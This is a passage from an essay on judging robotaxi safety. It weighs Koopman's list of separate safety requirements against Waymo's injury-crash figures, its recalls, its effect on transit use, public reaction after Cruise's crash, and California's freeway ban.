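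Koopman therefore treats safety as a list of separate requirements, where a good score on one can't make up for failing another. A car should drive defensively, obey the rules of the road except when there is a good reason not to, avoid shifting risk onto any identifiable group, and have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall. He borrows this approach from Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing", or choosing a solution that is good enough in every required respect instead of the best possible on a single measure. Koopman doesn't demand perfection, and he sees no reason to hold the cars back once they meet every requirement.

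Waymo's record on this list is mixed. It has had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, so there is no sign that it has made its passengers safer at the expense of these groups. But the data don't separate construction workers or emergency crews, the people most exposed when a car enters a closed lane or drives into an emergency scene. The recalls show that Waymo has repeatedly failed the list's requirements on road rules and defects.

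Koopman also wants to count robotaxis' effect on all travel, because they might draw people away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cancel out its benefit, but this understates its case. If its injury rate is 82% below the human one, its cars could drive more than five times the miles they replaced before injury crashes rose. That calculation covers only miles that people would otherwise have driven, so it doesn't address Koopman's concern.

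Koopman's argument is partly a prediction about what the public will tolerate. Public anger matters because it can end a service that would have saved lives, though a defender of robotaxis could object that it is a poor reason to let more people die. Cruise lost its permit after its 2023 crash and eventually shut down. Koopman's argument is also about fairness, which doesn't depend on public opinion. A pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi has a reasonable complaint if the cars make walking more dangerous, even if they make riding much safer.

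Strict requirements can also lead to deaths if they keep a safer car off the road. This harm is smaller when a regulator restricts only the driving that breaks a requirement. California's freeway ban still let Waymo carry passengers on surface streets, where the evidence that its cars prevent injuries is strongest. We don't know whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes, because Waymo hasn't published a comparison with human drivers on freeways.
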